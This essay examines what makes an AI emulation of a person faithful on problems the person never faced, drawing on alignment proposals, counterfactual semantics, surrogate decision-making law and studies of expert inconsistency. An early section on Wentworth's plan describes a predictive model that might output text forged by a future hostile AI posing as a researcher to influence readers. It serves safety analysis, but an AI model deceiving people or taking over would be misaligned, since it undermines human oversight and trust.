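# What counts as a faithful emulation on problems a person never faced

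## Emulating a researcher when no answer exists to check against

An emulation of a person is a system meant to think and act as that person would. Engineers could in principle copy it from the person's brain, but in practice they give an AI model the person's record, which is the writings, answers, interviews and choices the person has left behind. The person is the original, and fidelity is the degree to which the emulation matches the original in some stated respect. For many uses, it is enough for the emulation to sound like the original. Some AI safety proposals require more. They would have a model imitate particular researchers and work on problems that those researchers never worked on and that their records do not answer. Nobody can then compare the emulation's answer with the original's, so it is unclear what "faithful" should mean.

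### The proposal

The researchers to be emulated usually work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The simplest version of the idea comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as johnswentworth. He proposes simulating a group of alignment researchers and having them solve the problem. He argues that the simulation will do no worse than the researchers would have done, and may do better because a computer can run it faster than real time. Imitation is also a simple training target, and about as well aligned as the people imitated. Wentworth lists the plan under "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and calls it easily the best of them.

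A forum post called *Just Imitate Humans?* describes one way to gather the data. Willing people would sit in a house with a computer and type responses to images, videos and audio files, and a model would learn from the logs how the group responds. Many copies of the model would then run, each much faster than a human thinks. Because this scheme copies a group, no individual has to be recognisable in the result. Wentworth's version imitates named individuals. He notes that a model could easily imitate his later work if he spends the coming decades repeating himself, but the imitation would be useful only where it went beyond what he has already written.

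The "no worse" argument depends entirely on fidelity, because an imitation has the researchers' skill and good intentions only to the extent that it matches them. On a new problem, nobody can check how close the match is. How much a small mismatch matters is disputed. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction.

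### Simulating a researcher or predicting a text

Wentworth then distinguishes two plans that people tend to confuse. The ideal plan is to simulate the researchers themselves, as uploaded minds, for a long time in a stable environment suited to research. People usually mean training a language model to predict research writing and then prompting it for, say, a johnswentworth post from the year 2050.

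Given a prompt of that kind, the model predicts the text most likely to follow a page that opens with this name and this date. A good prediction has to account for every way such a page could come about. If the model predicts that a hostile AI will probably have taken over by 2050, the most likely author is that AI, writing under Wentworth's name to influence whoever reads the page. Wentworth does not know how wide the range is between a poor predictor, whose output would be useless here, and an excellent one, whose output would be dangerous, or whether it is wide enough to work in. He advises asking for dates near the present and reading the output before asking for more.

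Simulating a researcher in a quiet room raises a counterfactual question, about what would have happened had things been different. Wentworth thinks prompting cannot pose such a question. Someone would have to change the model's internal picture of the world, and he judged the techniques for doing so promising but basic. Even then, one would have to describe the quiet room in detail rather than only specify that no AI takeover occurs. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to humanity avoiding a takeover, the futures without one are mostly strange, with a nuclear war or an asteroid in them, and hardly any contain researchers getting on with their work.

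The distinction matters for fidelity because the two plans have different targets. A page forged by a future AI could be a perfectly accurate prediction and contain nothing of Wentworth. Simulation has the right target, the person, but puts that person in a setting the original will never experience. As a compromise, one commenter under the post suggested letting the simulated researcher relive the same stretch of time repeatedly, with written notes from earlier rounds but no memory of them, and occasionally asking the real researcher whether the predictions are still accurate. This check is available as long as the original is alive, willing and able to answer.

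Suppose an alignment researcher has written papers, code and forum comments for fifteen years. Someone asks her whether a safety test that works on a single AI model still works on a thousand copies that talk to one another, a problem she has never considered. She might look for a proof, run an experiment with a few small models, or decline the problem because it looks badly posed or a colleague is better placed to take it. She has done all three with other problems. If her emulation is asked the same question and starts on a proof, is it being faithful to her?

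### What the Roadmap asks of an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) supplied much of the vocabulary for questions like this in *Whole Brain Emulation*. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

A footnote defines simulation and emulation strictly. A system has a state *x(t)*, and a rule *f* maps that state and the current input *I* to the next state, so that *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*. The output is some function of the state. A second system, with state *X(t)* and rule *F*, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

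A model can agree with a researcher on every problem in her record and still follow a different rule from hers. If it does, that agreement doesn't guarantee that it will answer the next problem as she would.

The Roadmap also lists levels of success, from a bare inventory of brain parts upwards. Three of them concern particular people:

- **Level 5, individual brain emulation.** The emulation's activity is more similar to that of the original brain than to that of any other brain, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills.
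- **Level 6a, social role-fit emulation.** The emulation can fill a particular social role, such as a job. In the limiting case it passes a personalised Turing test: outsiders who know the person cannot tell whether a response came from the person or from the emulation.
- **Level 6c, personal identity emulation.** The emulation is correctly described as a continuation of the original, either as the very same person or as a surviving successor.

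Sandberg and Bostrom call level 6 poorly understood and hard to turn into a test, and they analyze only levels 1 to 5. Wentworth's plan needs something close to 6a. It doesn't need 6c, because a copy could do the research whether or not it counts as the researcher.

None of these levels settles whether the attempted proof was faithful. Level 5 tests whether the emulation resembles the researcher more than it resembles her colleagues, and it could pass that test yet attempt a proof where she would have run an experiment. Level 6a relies on judges who know her. They could say whether the draft proof reads like her work, but not whether she would have attempted a proof at all, because they have never seen her face this problem.

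Sandberg and Bostrom add a more useful clause to their definition. Emulations may behave differently from the original, and from each other, because of noise or chaos, as long as they stay within the range expected of the original under the same conditions. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two copies have nothing in common, and as few as three neurons can form such a system. No model could therefore match a brain step for step for long. They suggest a softer standard, which is to keep the model's error smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation will then be practically indistinguishable from one way the original could have behaved.

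In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) applies the same idea to AI clones of people and calls it climate fidelity. The clone should match the probabilities of the person's possible responses, and should drift from the original only in ways the original might have drifted from itself. Brunet also distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, since even an invented character can be fully human-like.

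On this view, there may be more than one faithful reply to the problem about the thousand copies. If the researcher would have tried theory on some days and an experiment on others, an emulation that does either is within her range. The clause gives no method for finding that range. Sandberg and Bostrom had less need of one, because a sufficiently exact copy of a brain would have the same range as the original, whereas a model trained on her papers might not.

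### What today's emulations copy

Copying a particular human brain is still far off. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Newer projects are still gathering data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a brain model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, which the team hopes to collect over five years. The project will use functional MRI, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too coarse for emulation because it cannot resolve single neurons.

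The emulations that people use are built from text and talk. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he first used it to draft text and then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. A system like this copies Allaire's behaviour without access to the mechanism in his head that produced it, so it is a simulation by the Roadmap's strict definition, though it is an emulation in the looser sense.

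Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, a model of the researcher given the thousand-copies problem will produce a fluent plan in her manner, whether or not anything in her would have led to it. Copying the mechanism would not by definition guarantee faithfulness either. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, and no such reference exists for a new problem.

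### Why the usual test stops working

The usual way to measure fidelity is to hide part of a person's record and ask the emulation to fill it in. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours, and the participant then completed surveys. A language model received this material, without the answers to the questions being tested, and had to respond as that person. On a standard social survey, its answers matched the person's 72.8% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model came fairly close to the best score one could reasonably expect. A model given only age, sex, politics and similar details scored 60.4%, about the same as always guessing the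 most common answer.

Some tests go further beyond what a person has already said. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes HugAgent, a benchmark for which researchers interviewed 54 people and had models predict their replies to hypothetical situations that the interviews had not covered. The best model scored 68.61% on those, compared with 77.56% for inferring what people currently believed and 85.66% for people's agreement with themselves. Although the situations were new to the models, the participants had to answer every one so that the predictions could be scored.

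Work on scientists follows the same design, with papers in place of survey answers. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers, gave models each person's older topics and held back the newest. The models had to reconstruct how the researcher approached the held-back work, and three senior doctoral students rated a sample of the attempts. Given only the older topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases and only imitated earlier papers in 51%. *MirrorMind* (2025) sets an easier task. Agents built from the publications of 200 scientists had to pick the paper that the scientist wrote next from ten summaries. They were right about half the time, compared with 37% to 42% for the same language models without the added memory.

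These are sensible tests, and a high score on them is some reason to trust an emulation on nearby problems. The drop in HugAgent and the 2% in Gu and colleagues' study suggest that this reason gets weaker as problems get further from anything in the record. Tests built on publications also include almost none of the researcher's refusals, because she usually publishes nothing when she declines a problem. An emulation that never turned anything down could therefore score very well on them.

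Checking whether the emulation's work is correct does not show whether it is faithful. If it produces a valid proof about the thousand copies, that is valuable, but the researcher might never have found it. If it makes a mistake that she would have made too, it is faithful even though it is wrong. People want fidelity most on problems where correctness is hard to check, because there they would be relying on the researcher's judgement.

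### Three ways for the answer to be missing

Sometimes the answer is missing only because nobody has asked for it. The researcher may already have a response to the thousand-copies problem, and an evaluator can ask her for it, as HugAgent asked its participants. Her reply needs careful interpretation, since what she says in five minutes may differ from what she would do with a free month. But it is still evidence, and a poor match with it counts against the emulation.

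In other cases nobody can observe the answer, even if there is one. The researcher may have died, or the question may be about what she would do with ten undisturbed years in Wentworth's quiet room, which she won't get. If she worked on the problem herself, we could compare her work with the emulation's, but we would no longer need the emulation for that problem. We would also see only one course her work could take, because she could not come to the problem fresh a second time. The remaining evidence is indirect: how she handled similar problems, what her colleagues expect of her, and what she predicts about herself.

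There may also be no fact about what the researcher would have done. "She receives the problem" doesn't specify the day, what she read that morning or whether an experiment has just failed. Adding such details might settle what she would do, or might leave only probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether claims of this kind have a definite truth value at all. If there is no single thing she would have done, more of her notebooks won't reveal it, and an emulation that starts on a proof has not missed anything. Someone who mistakes this for a gap in the record will keep collecting data and blaming the model. The opposite error is at least as tempting for anyone defending an emulation. They may claim there was never a fact of the matter when a phone call to the researcher would have shown that there was one and that the emulation got it wrong.

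## Whether there is a fact about what the person would have done

On the most direct definition, a faithful answer is the one the original would have given. This definition relies on counterfactuals of the form "Had the original faced problem P, they would have done A." For the researcher, one example is "Had she faced the thousand-copies problem, she would have tried a proof." Philosophers call the first half of a counterfactual its antecedent and the second half its consequent. If one such counterfactual is true for each new problem, an emulation has a definite answer to match, even if nobody can find out what it is. If none is true, fidelity has to mean something else.

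### The closest possible worlds

The standard analysis of counterfactuals uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker proposed that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the one world most like ours where its antecedent is true. David Lewis's 1973 version also ranks worlds by similarity but allows ties, so the consequent has to hold, roughly, in all the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. In the researcher's case, her training, habits and colleagues are the same in those worlds, which differ from ours only enough for the problem to reach her.

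Lewis asked what would follow if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. They could both have been French or both Italian, and neither world is closer to ours. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, this assumption was the first point on which the two disagreed. It commits Stalnaker to Conditional Excluded Middle, the principle that either the consequent would have held or it would not have. Lewis gave up the principle, holding it false that the composers would both have been French and also false that they would not both have been French.

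Stalnaker later softened his position. Hájek (2025) explains in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that, on Stalnaker's revised view, when nothing singles out a closest world, we pick one arbitrarily, and a counterfactual that is true on some picks and false on others is indeterminate.

Suppose that in one of the closest worlds a student brings the researcher the problem on Tuesday and she tries a proof. In another, equally close, the student brings it on Thursday and she runs an experiment. In every other closest world she does one or the other. Stalnaker's original account still gives a single right answer. On Lewis's account, it is false that she would have tried a proof and false that she would have run an experiment, but true that she would have done one or the other. A follower of Lewis could therefore fault an emulation that declined the problem, but could not fault one for choosing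 the proof over the experiment.

All of this assumes that similarity picks out sensible worlds. Hájek once accepted the standard analysis but now rejects it, partly because of cases like this one from *Most Counterfactuals are False*. A coin that nobody ever tosses is wired to a machine that would destroy the world if the coin landed tails and do nothing if it landed heads. Worlds where it lands heads are far more like ours, so the analysis seems to imply that the coin would have landed heads if tossed. That cannot be right if the toss is a matter of chance.

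The researcher's case has the same structure. In the actual world she never worked on the thousand copies. A world where she receives the problem and declines it stays closer to ours than one where she spends six months on a proof, so plain similarity would favour "she would have declined" for nearly every new problem. Lewis argued in his defence that approximate resemblance in particular events counts for little or nothing. Hájek replies that even a little is enough to favour heads, and that if it counts for nothing, the word "similar" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

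### Hájek's argument from chance

Hájek's main argument would survive a better definition of similarity. Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, sets out its premises most clearly. Applied to the researcher, they run as follows:

1. Had she faced the problem, there would have been some chance of her not trying a proof.
2. Whatever would have had a chance of happening might have happened. So she might not have tried a proof.
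3. "She would have tried a proof" and "she might not have tried a proof" cannot both be true.
4. It is therefore false that she would have tried a proof.

The same steps imply that it is false that she would have run an experiment and also false that she would have declined. The claim that "would" and "might not" clash is supported by how odd it sounds to say that a coin would land heads if tossed, but might land tails. Kocurek notes that hardly anyone who resists Hájek's conclusion rejects either this clash or the step from chance to "might".

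Hájek illustrates the mistake with a story borrowed from Stalnaker. Two people toss a fair coin, and a thief runs off with it before they can look. If they argue about how it landed, one of them is right. If the thief takes the coin before the toss and they argue about how it would have landed, Hájek thinks both are wrong, because there is no fact about how it would have landed. Someone who insists that the researcher would have tried a proof may be making the same mistake.

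Hájek argues that being very likely to do something does not make it true that a person would have done it. Suppose we count "she would" as true whenever the chance is above 95%, and she has a 97% chance of using her favourite method on each of a hundred new problems, independently of the others. Then for each problem it is true that she would use that method. Together, the hundred claims imply that she would use it every time. But the chance of that is 0.97 to the power of 100, or a little under 5%. So there is a 95.2% chance that she departs from the method at least once, and by the same rule she would depart from it, which is a contradiction. With a higher threshold, the same contradiction arises over a larger number of problems. To avoid it, we have to give up either the threshold or the step of combining the claims, and Hájek gives up the threshold.

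Determinism does not guarantee a single answer to what the researcher would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom's rule needs a complete state and an exact input, and "she faces the problem" specifies neither. Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who points out that ordinary antecedents are too unspecific to feed into deterministic laws. Even if physics determines how each exact toss of a coin ends, supposing only that someone tossed it does not determine the result. An engineer with a perfect copy of the researcher's brain could fill in every detail and get one answer, but only for that moment and that wording of the question.

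By Hájek's reasoning, it is also false that a cup would have fallen if someone had let go of it, because a gust of wind or a quick hand might have saved it. He accepts this and holds that most counterfactuals people utter are false. Claims about people are therefore not unusual in being false in this sense. Hájek distinguishes the cup from the coin by degree. The claim about the cup is approximately true because the chance of its falling is very close to 1, and people treat it as true, just as they do the claim that France is hexagonal. "She would have replied in English" is probably approximately true of the researcher as well. If her chance of trying a proof is 60%, "she would have tried a proof" is not even approximately true.

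Hájek replaces similarity with conditional chance, the chance of one thing given another. "If A, it would be that C" is true only if *ch(C | A) = 1*, where *ch* gives the chances at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A. If the chance is some lower number *p*, it is true instead that if A had happened, it is *p* probable that C would have. An emulation could match that probability. The choice of time matters, though. Hájek suggests that people typically imagine a moment when the antecedent had its best chance of coming true. For the researcher, that might be the year her colleagues began running large groups of models. Her chances of trying a proof might have been different five years earlier.

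### What the replies leave to match

Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends the single answer. He finds it hard to deny that Bizet and Verdi either would or would not both have been French if they had been compatriots, and he notes that Lewis admitted his own verdict sounds like a contradiction. Since no ordinary fact settles the matter, Stefánsson adds "counterfacts", which he takes to be a basic part of reality that ordinary facts do not determine. In his formal model, a possibility is a pair of worlds. The first describes what happens, and the second describes what would have happened under some supposition. Two possibilities can share the first world and differ in the second, so the researcher's brain, notebooks and surroundings could be exactly the same whether she would have tried a proof or run an experiment.

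This blocks Hájek's argument by denying that "might not" rules out "would". For Stefánsson, "she might not have tried a proof" can mean merely that ordinary facts do not rule out her doing something else, and it may still be true that she would have tried one. His view requires a fact that nobody can observe. He even accepts the unwelcome consequence that there is a fact about exactly how an unspecified event would have happened.

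Stefánsson does explain how to form beliefs about counterfacts. A person's confidence that B would have happened if A had should equal the average of the chances of B given A under their different hypotheses, weighted by their confidence in each hypothesis. The formula is *Cr(A □→ B) = Σ Cr(CHᵢ) · Chᵢ(B | A)*, where *Cr* is the person's confidence, the box-arrow stands for "would", and each *CHᵢ* is a hypothesis about the chances. Suppose a colleague is 60% sure that the researcher leans towards theory, which would give her an 80% chance of trying a proof, and 40% sure that she leans towards experiments, which would make the chance 30%. The colleague should then be 60% confident that she would have tried a proof (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). Anyone building an emulation would collect the same evidence and arrive at the same number, even if they didn't believe in counterfacts.

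Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, sets a weaker standard for "would". On his account, a counterfactual is true if and only if the conditional chance of the consequent is very high, so it can be true despite a small chance of exceptions. This fits ordinary speech about cups and matches. But if "very high" means any fixed number below 1, the argument about the hundred problems applies, and combining true counterfactuals can produce a false one. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, also questions why conditionals should be treated probabilistically when other parts of language are not.

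Kocurek thinks such claims are unsettled rather than false, like some claims about the future. If it is a matter of chance whether a coin will land heads tomorrow, "it will land heads" is not yet settled, but few people would call it false today. He also cites how confident people are in such claims as evidence. Nearly everyone should be almost certain that if someone flipped a fair coin a billion times, it would land heads at least once, but nobody should believe that it would have a 100% chance of doing so. Hájek's view gives these two claims the same meaning, so it cannot explain the difference. Similarly, a colleague who says the researcher would "probably" have tried a proof seems to be making a sensible estimate, but on Hájek's view the claim that the researcher would have tried it is certainly false.

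This is a good point against Hájek's account of the word "would", but it does not supply the missing answer. Kocurek acknowledges that a claim about a coin that nobody tosses is never settled, unlike a claim about tomorrow's toss. Schwarz objects that Kocurek's theory does not explain what must be the case for a counterfactual to be true.

The accounts give different verdicts on "she would have tried a proof":

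| Account | If the chance was 60% | If the chance was 99.9% | What an emulation could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hájek | False | False, but approximately true | Her chances |
| Leitgeb | False | True, if 99.9% counts as very high | One answer where she was nearly certain to give it, otherwise her chances |
| Stefánsson | True or false, and nobody can observe which | The same, but very probably true | One answer in principle, her chances in practice |
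| Kocurek | Unsettled | Unsettled, but very probably true | Her chances |

The disagreement about truth therefore makes little difference to how to build or test an emulation. Only Stefánsson holds that the hard cases have a single answer, and nobody could score an emulation against that answer.

It is less clear which chances to use. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, argues that the right quantity is the chance of the consequent under the counterfactual supposition of the antecedent, and that philosophers have wrongly identified this with conditional chance. The distinction could matter for the researcher if she mostly takes up problems that look provable. The chance that she attempts a proof, given that she is working on a problem, is then high, and her papers will show this. But the chance may be much lower if someone hands her a problem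 she would not have picked.

### Courts that have to answer the question

Courts have had to decide what a person would have chosen when the person could no longer answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines the substituted judgment standard as one under which a surrogate reconstructs what a patient would have wanted in the circumstances if able to decide. English judges developed the idea in the nineteenth century so that they could give a mentally incapacitated person's money to needy relatives whom the person would have wanted to help. American courts later applied it to life support.

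*Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa, 2008) examines three of the American cases. Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, suffered brain damage during a hernia operation in 1979 and never regained consciousness. His friend and superior, Father Eichner, asked a court for permission to remove the respirator. Fox had left no written instructions, but when discussing an earlier case he had agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator only if the patient is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. The judge asked what Fox would choose if he became competent for a moment, and concluded that he would have the respirator removed.

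The philosopher Edward Wierenga found a flaw in this reasoning. If Fox were competent, he would be conscious, so his own condition for removing the respirator would not be met and he would refuse to have it removed. The judge had imagined Fox as competent to work out what he would choose, but this removed the unconsciousness on which his choice depended.

Fox had discussed the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, a 21-year-old who lapsed into a coma in 1975. The New Jersey court in her case had described the imagined situation more carefully, supposing that she was miraculously lucid for an interval, knew her condition was irreversible and would soon return to it. Wierenga replied that this would not settle Fox's case either, because a man who has just woken by a miracle might beg his doctors to wait for another one, and Fox had never said what he would want then.

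Nagasawa repairs the test by separating the person who answers from the situation the answer is about. The question becomes what a competent Fox would consent to for the unconscious Fox in the actual world. The competent Fox would see that the patient meets both of his conditions and would agree to remove the respirator.

Wierenga's objection applies to Wentworth's plan to put simulated researchers in a quiet room. The researcher declines some problems because a colleague is better placed to take them. The quiet room may contain no such colleague, and it offers years of free time. If her emulation starts on a proof there, it may be doing what she would do in that room but would never do at her desk. To fix this, Nagasawa would ask the emulation what she should do at her desk, with her actual colleagues and deadlines. That removes the distortion, but the emulation would then report what she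 would recommend, which is not always what she would do.

The third case, that of John Storar, is harder. Storar was a 52-year-old New Yorker with terminal bladder cancer and a mental age of about 18 months, and he had never been able to make a medical decision. His mother asked a court to stop his blood transfusions. The trial judge agreed, finding that Storar would prefer this if he could decide and express his preference. Nagasawa argues that nobody could determine whether that claim is true. Nobody can describe the closest possible world in which Storar is competent, because he had never made a choice from which to infer what he would value there. Two such worlds might also be equally close, with Storar agreeing to stop the transfusions in one and refusing in the other. Nagasawa notes that Lewis's theory would then make the judge's claim false.

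The New York Court of Appeals thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would have chosen if he were competent, and quoted an expert who compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" We can't answer it by saying that any competent person, or the average person, would have stopped the transfusions, because people disagreed strongly about the case and nothing shows that a competent Storar would have been average.

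Nagasawa's argument does not fully establish that there was no answer. Nobody can describe the closest world, but this shows only that nobody could know what Storar would have chosen, and Nagasawa leaves open whether the difficulty is only practical. There would be no answer if several worlds tied for closest. In either case, the judge had no evidence about Storar's choices. The researcher has left evidence of fifteen years of choices, so she is much closer to Fox, at least on problems she had the ability to tackle.

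### What fits the life the person endorsed

Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, propose replacing the counterfactual standard, under which a surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. On their proposal, the surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued, including the effect the patient wanted to have on others. Asking what the patient would choose remains a useful rule of thumb, because people usually choose in line with their values. But the new standard depends on values the patient actually held, so it doesn't require facts about imaginary situations.

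The two standards give different answers when people act against their own values. Phillips and Wendler describe an unconscious patient who needs intravenous antibiotics and who always refused injections. They think the surrogate should refuse the antibiotics if her religion forbade injections, but accept them if she refused out of a fear of needles that she considered baseless and regretted, even though she would have turned them down. The philosopher Daniel Brudney argues instead that a surrogate should continue the life the patient actually led. Phillips and Wendler object with the example of a man who loved his family, but who became angry under the stress of medical decisions, ignored his family's interests and apologised afterwards. They see little value in a surrogate continuing that pattern once he can no longer decide.

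Other critics doubt that the proposal changes much. In *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (2015), Phillips and Wendler report that Rebecca Dresser expects surrogates and clinicians to weigh roughly the same concerns under either interpretation, and that Ho Mun Chan finds no significant difference from the standard one. Phillips and Wendler answer that their approach respects the patient's values, which is the purpose of substituted judgment, without requiring anyone to reproduce a decision. Dresser may well be right about most hospital cases, but the case of the patient who regretted her fear of needles shows that the two standards can require opposite treatments.

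They can also give different answers about the researcher. Suppose she often starts on proofs because experiments bore her, and has written that she regrets the months she lost this way. An emulation that matched her chances of choosing each approach would usually try a proof. One that followed the values she endorsed would run the experiment, which would make it a less accurate copy of her. Where she has expressed no such regret, her values may not favour any option. Phillips and Wendler accept this for patients. They say that several treatments may fit a life equally well, and that there is no point in guessing which pair of socks someone would have picked. By that standard, an emulation that declined every problem of this kind could be acceptable, even though it would match the researcher's chances poorly if she would have declined only one in ten.

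## How much experts vary when given the same problem twice

An emulation's builders would need to know how much the researcher's answers vary on the same problem before they could match her chances of giving each answer. Psychologists and forensic scientists have measured this variation in other experts by giving them the same case twice, weeks or months apart. Those experts often contradicted themselves, so an emulation could disagree with the researcher on a fair number of problems and still agree with her as often as she agrees with herself.

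### Which variation belongs to the person

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments. They focus mainly on organisations whose employees handle the same kind of case and ought to agree. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55% (Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*).

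The book splits this variability by where it comes from. Suppose a group of alignment researchers each score the same research proposals from 0 to 100. Some of them give higher scores than others across the board, which is level noise. Our researcher also has a soft spot for proposals that contain proofs, and she scores them higher than her general generosity would predict every time she sees one. That is stable pattern noise. She might also give the same proposal a lower score after a bad night's sleep, which is occasion noise. The squares of these quantities add up to the total:

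*system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²*

Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise are each measured as a standard deviation, and total noise is the square root of the sum of their squares. If level noise and stable pattern noise are 10 points each and occasion noise is 5, total noise is the square root of 225, or 15 points.

An insurance company would like to eliminate all 15 points of variation. An emulation should keep the researcher's generosity and her fondness for proofs, because they help distinguish her from her colleagues. Her own scores vary by only the 5 points of occasion noise, so an emulation whose scores varied by 15 points would be more like a researcher picked at random from the group.

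Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, object to calling the stable part noise. Their research tradition calls it a judgment policy, which they think reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience. Two people with different policies may honestly disagree. For an emulation, “judgment policy” is clearly the better description. Level noise can also come from a personal standard. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute variability among fingerprint examiners to implicit individual thresholds for reaching a decision.

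Giving an expert the same case twice measures occasion noise more directly than checking how badly a model predicts the expert's judgments. In a 1976 study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 insurance managers made hiring judgments from case files, and the researchers fitted a formula to each manager's judgments. The formulas' correlations with the judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Doherty and colleagues treat the variation the formulas didn't explain as inconsistency, but some of it could come from rules that the managers followed consistently and the formulas left out.

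### What happens when experts see a case again

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced software professionals how many hours they would need for each of 60 programming tasks. The professionals gave their estimates in three half-day sessions, about a month apart, and six of the tasks appeared twice. To compare two estimates, Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the larger by the smaller and subtracted one, so 10 hours followed by 15 hours is a 50% difference.

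The developers' first and second estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, with a median difference of 50%, and the correlation between them was 0.7. One developer estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30. The median difference was 11% for one developer and 88% for another. Seven people are too few to show how consistent software developers are in general, but these results are a good reason to measure each original's consistency separately instead of using a figure for their profession.

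In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kahneman and three co-authors reported that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61.

Fingerprint examiners usually reach the same decision when they see the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, giving each one 25 pairs of prints from the first test without saying that they had seen them before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that they came from different fingers. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

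Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. Changed decisions were concentrated on particular pairs of prints, usually the same pairs on which examiners disagreed with one another.

Fingerprint examiners repeated their mistakes much less often than their other decisions. Ulery and colleagues retested 226 cases in which an examiner had ruled out a true match, and the examiner made the same mistake in 68 of them, or 30%. The researchers estimated that a different examiner would have made it 19% of the time. So some of the mistakes were characteristic of the examiner, but most did not recur. An emulation of an examiner should make mistakes about as often as the original does and on similar prints, but it should not be required to make the same mistake on the same pair.

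A 2008 study by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler suggests that this variation is more than carelessness. They asked people to guess quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Vul and Pashler concluded that a guess is something like a sample from a range of answers the person finds plausible. If they are right, we learn only part of what the researcher thinks from a single answer.

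### Self-agreement as a standard of fidelity

These studies suggest a definition of fidelity that doesn't require a single right answer. An emulation is faithful if its answers differ from the original person's no more than that person's own answers differ when they are given the same problem twice. Sandberg and Bostrom's Roadmap allows an emulation to vary within the original's range, and measuring those differences would quantify that range.

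Park and colleagues built a version of it into their study of 1,052 Americans. Before collecting most of their data, they committed to a measure called normalized accuracy:

*normalized accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ participant's own consistency*

A score of 1 means that the simulation predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them two weeks later. The figures in the latest version of the paper give a score of 72.8% ÷ 79.5%, or about 0.92, for the social survey. The main text of that version now gives the two percentages side by side instead of leading with the ratio, because they are easier to understand.

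Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, offer a similar benchmark with public data. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks, then repeated a set of behavioural experiments and a pricing survey. A language model predicted each person's answers to the repeated parts from their other answers. It scored 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for people's consistency with their own earlier answers, and Toubia and colleagues give the ratio as 87.67%.

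Ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 are less impressive than they sound, because someone who knew nothing about the individuals would also get a high ratio. In Park and colleagues' survey, always choosing the most common answer scores 59.3%, which is 75% of people's own consistency. In Toubia and colleagues' data, random guessing scores 59.17%, or 72% of people's own consistency, because their measure gives credit for near misses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) illustrates the same kind of score with a twin that gets 0.833 for answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5.

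It is more informative to ask how far an emulation has moved from such a baseline towards the person's own consistency:

| | Baseline that ignores the person | Emulation | Person asked again | Emulation ÷ person | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, social survey | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |
| Toubia and colleagues, 17 tasks | 59.17% (random guessing) | 71.72% | 81.72% | 88% | 56% |

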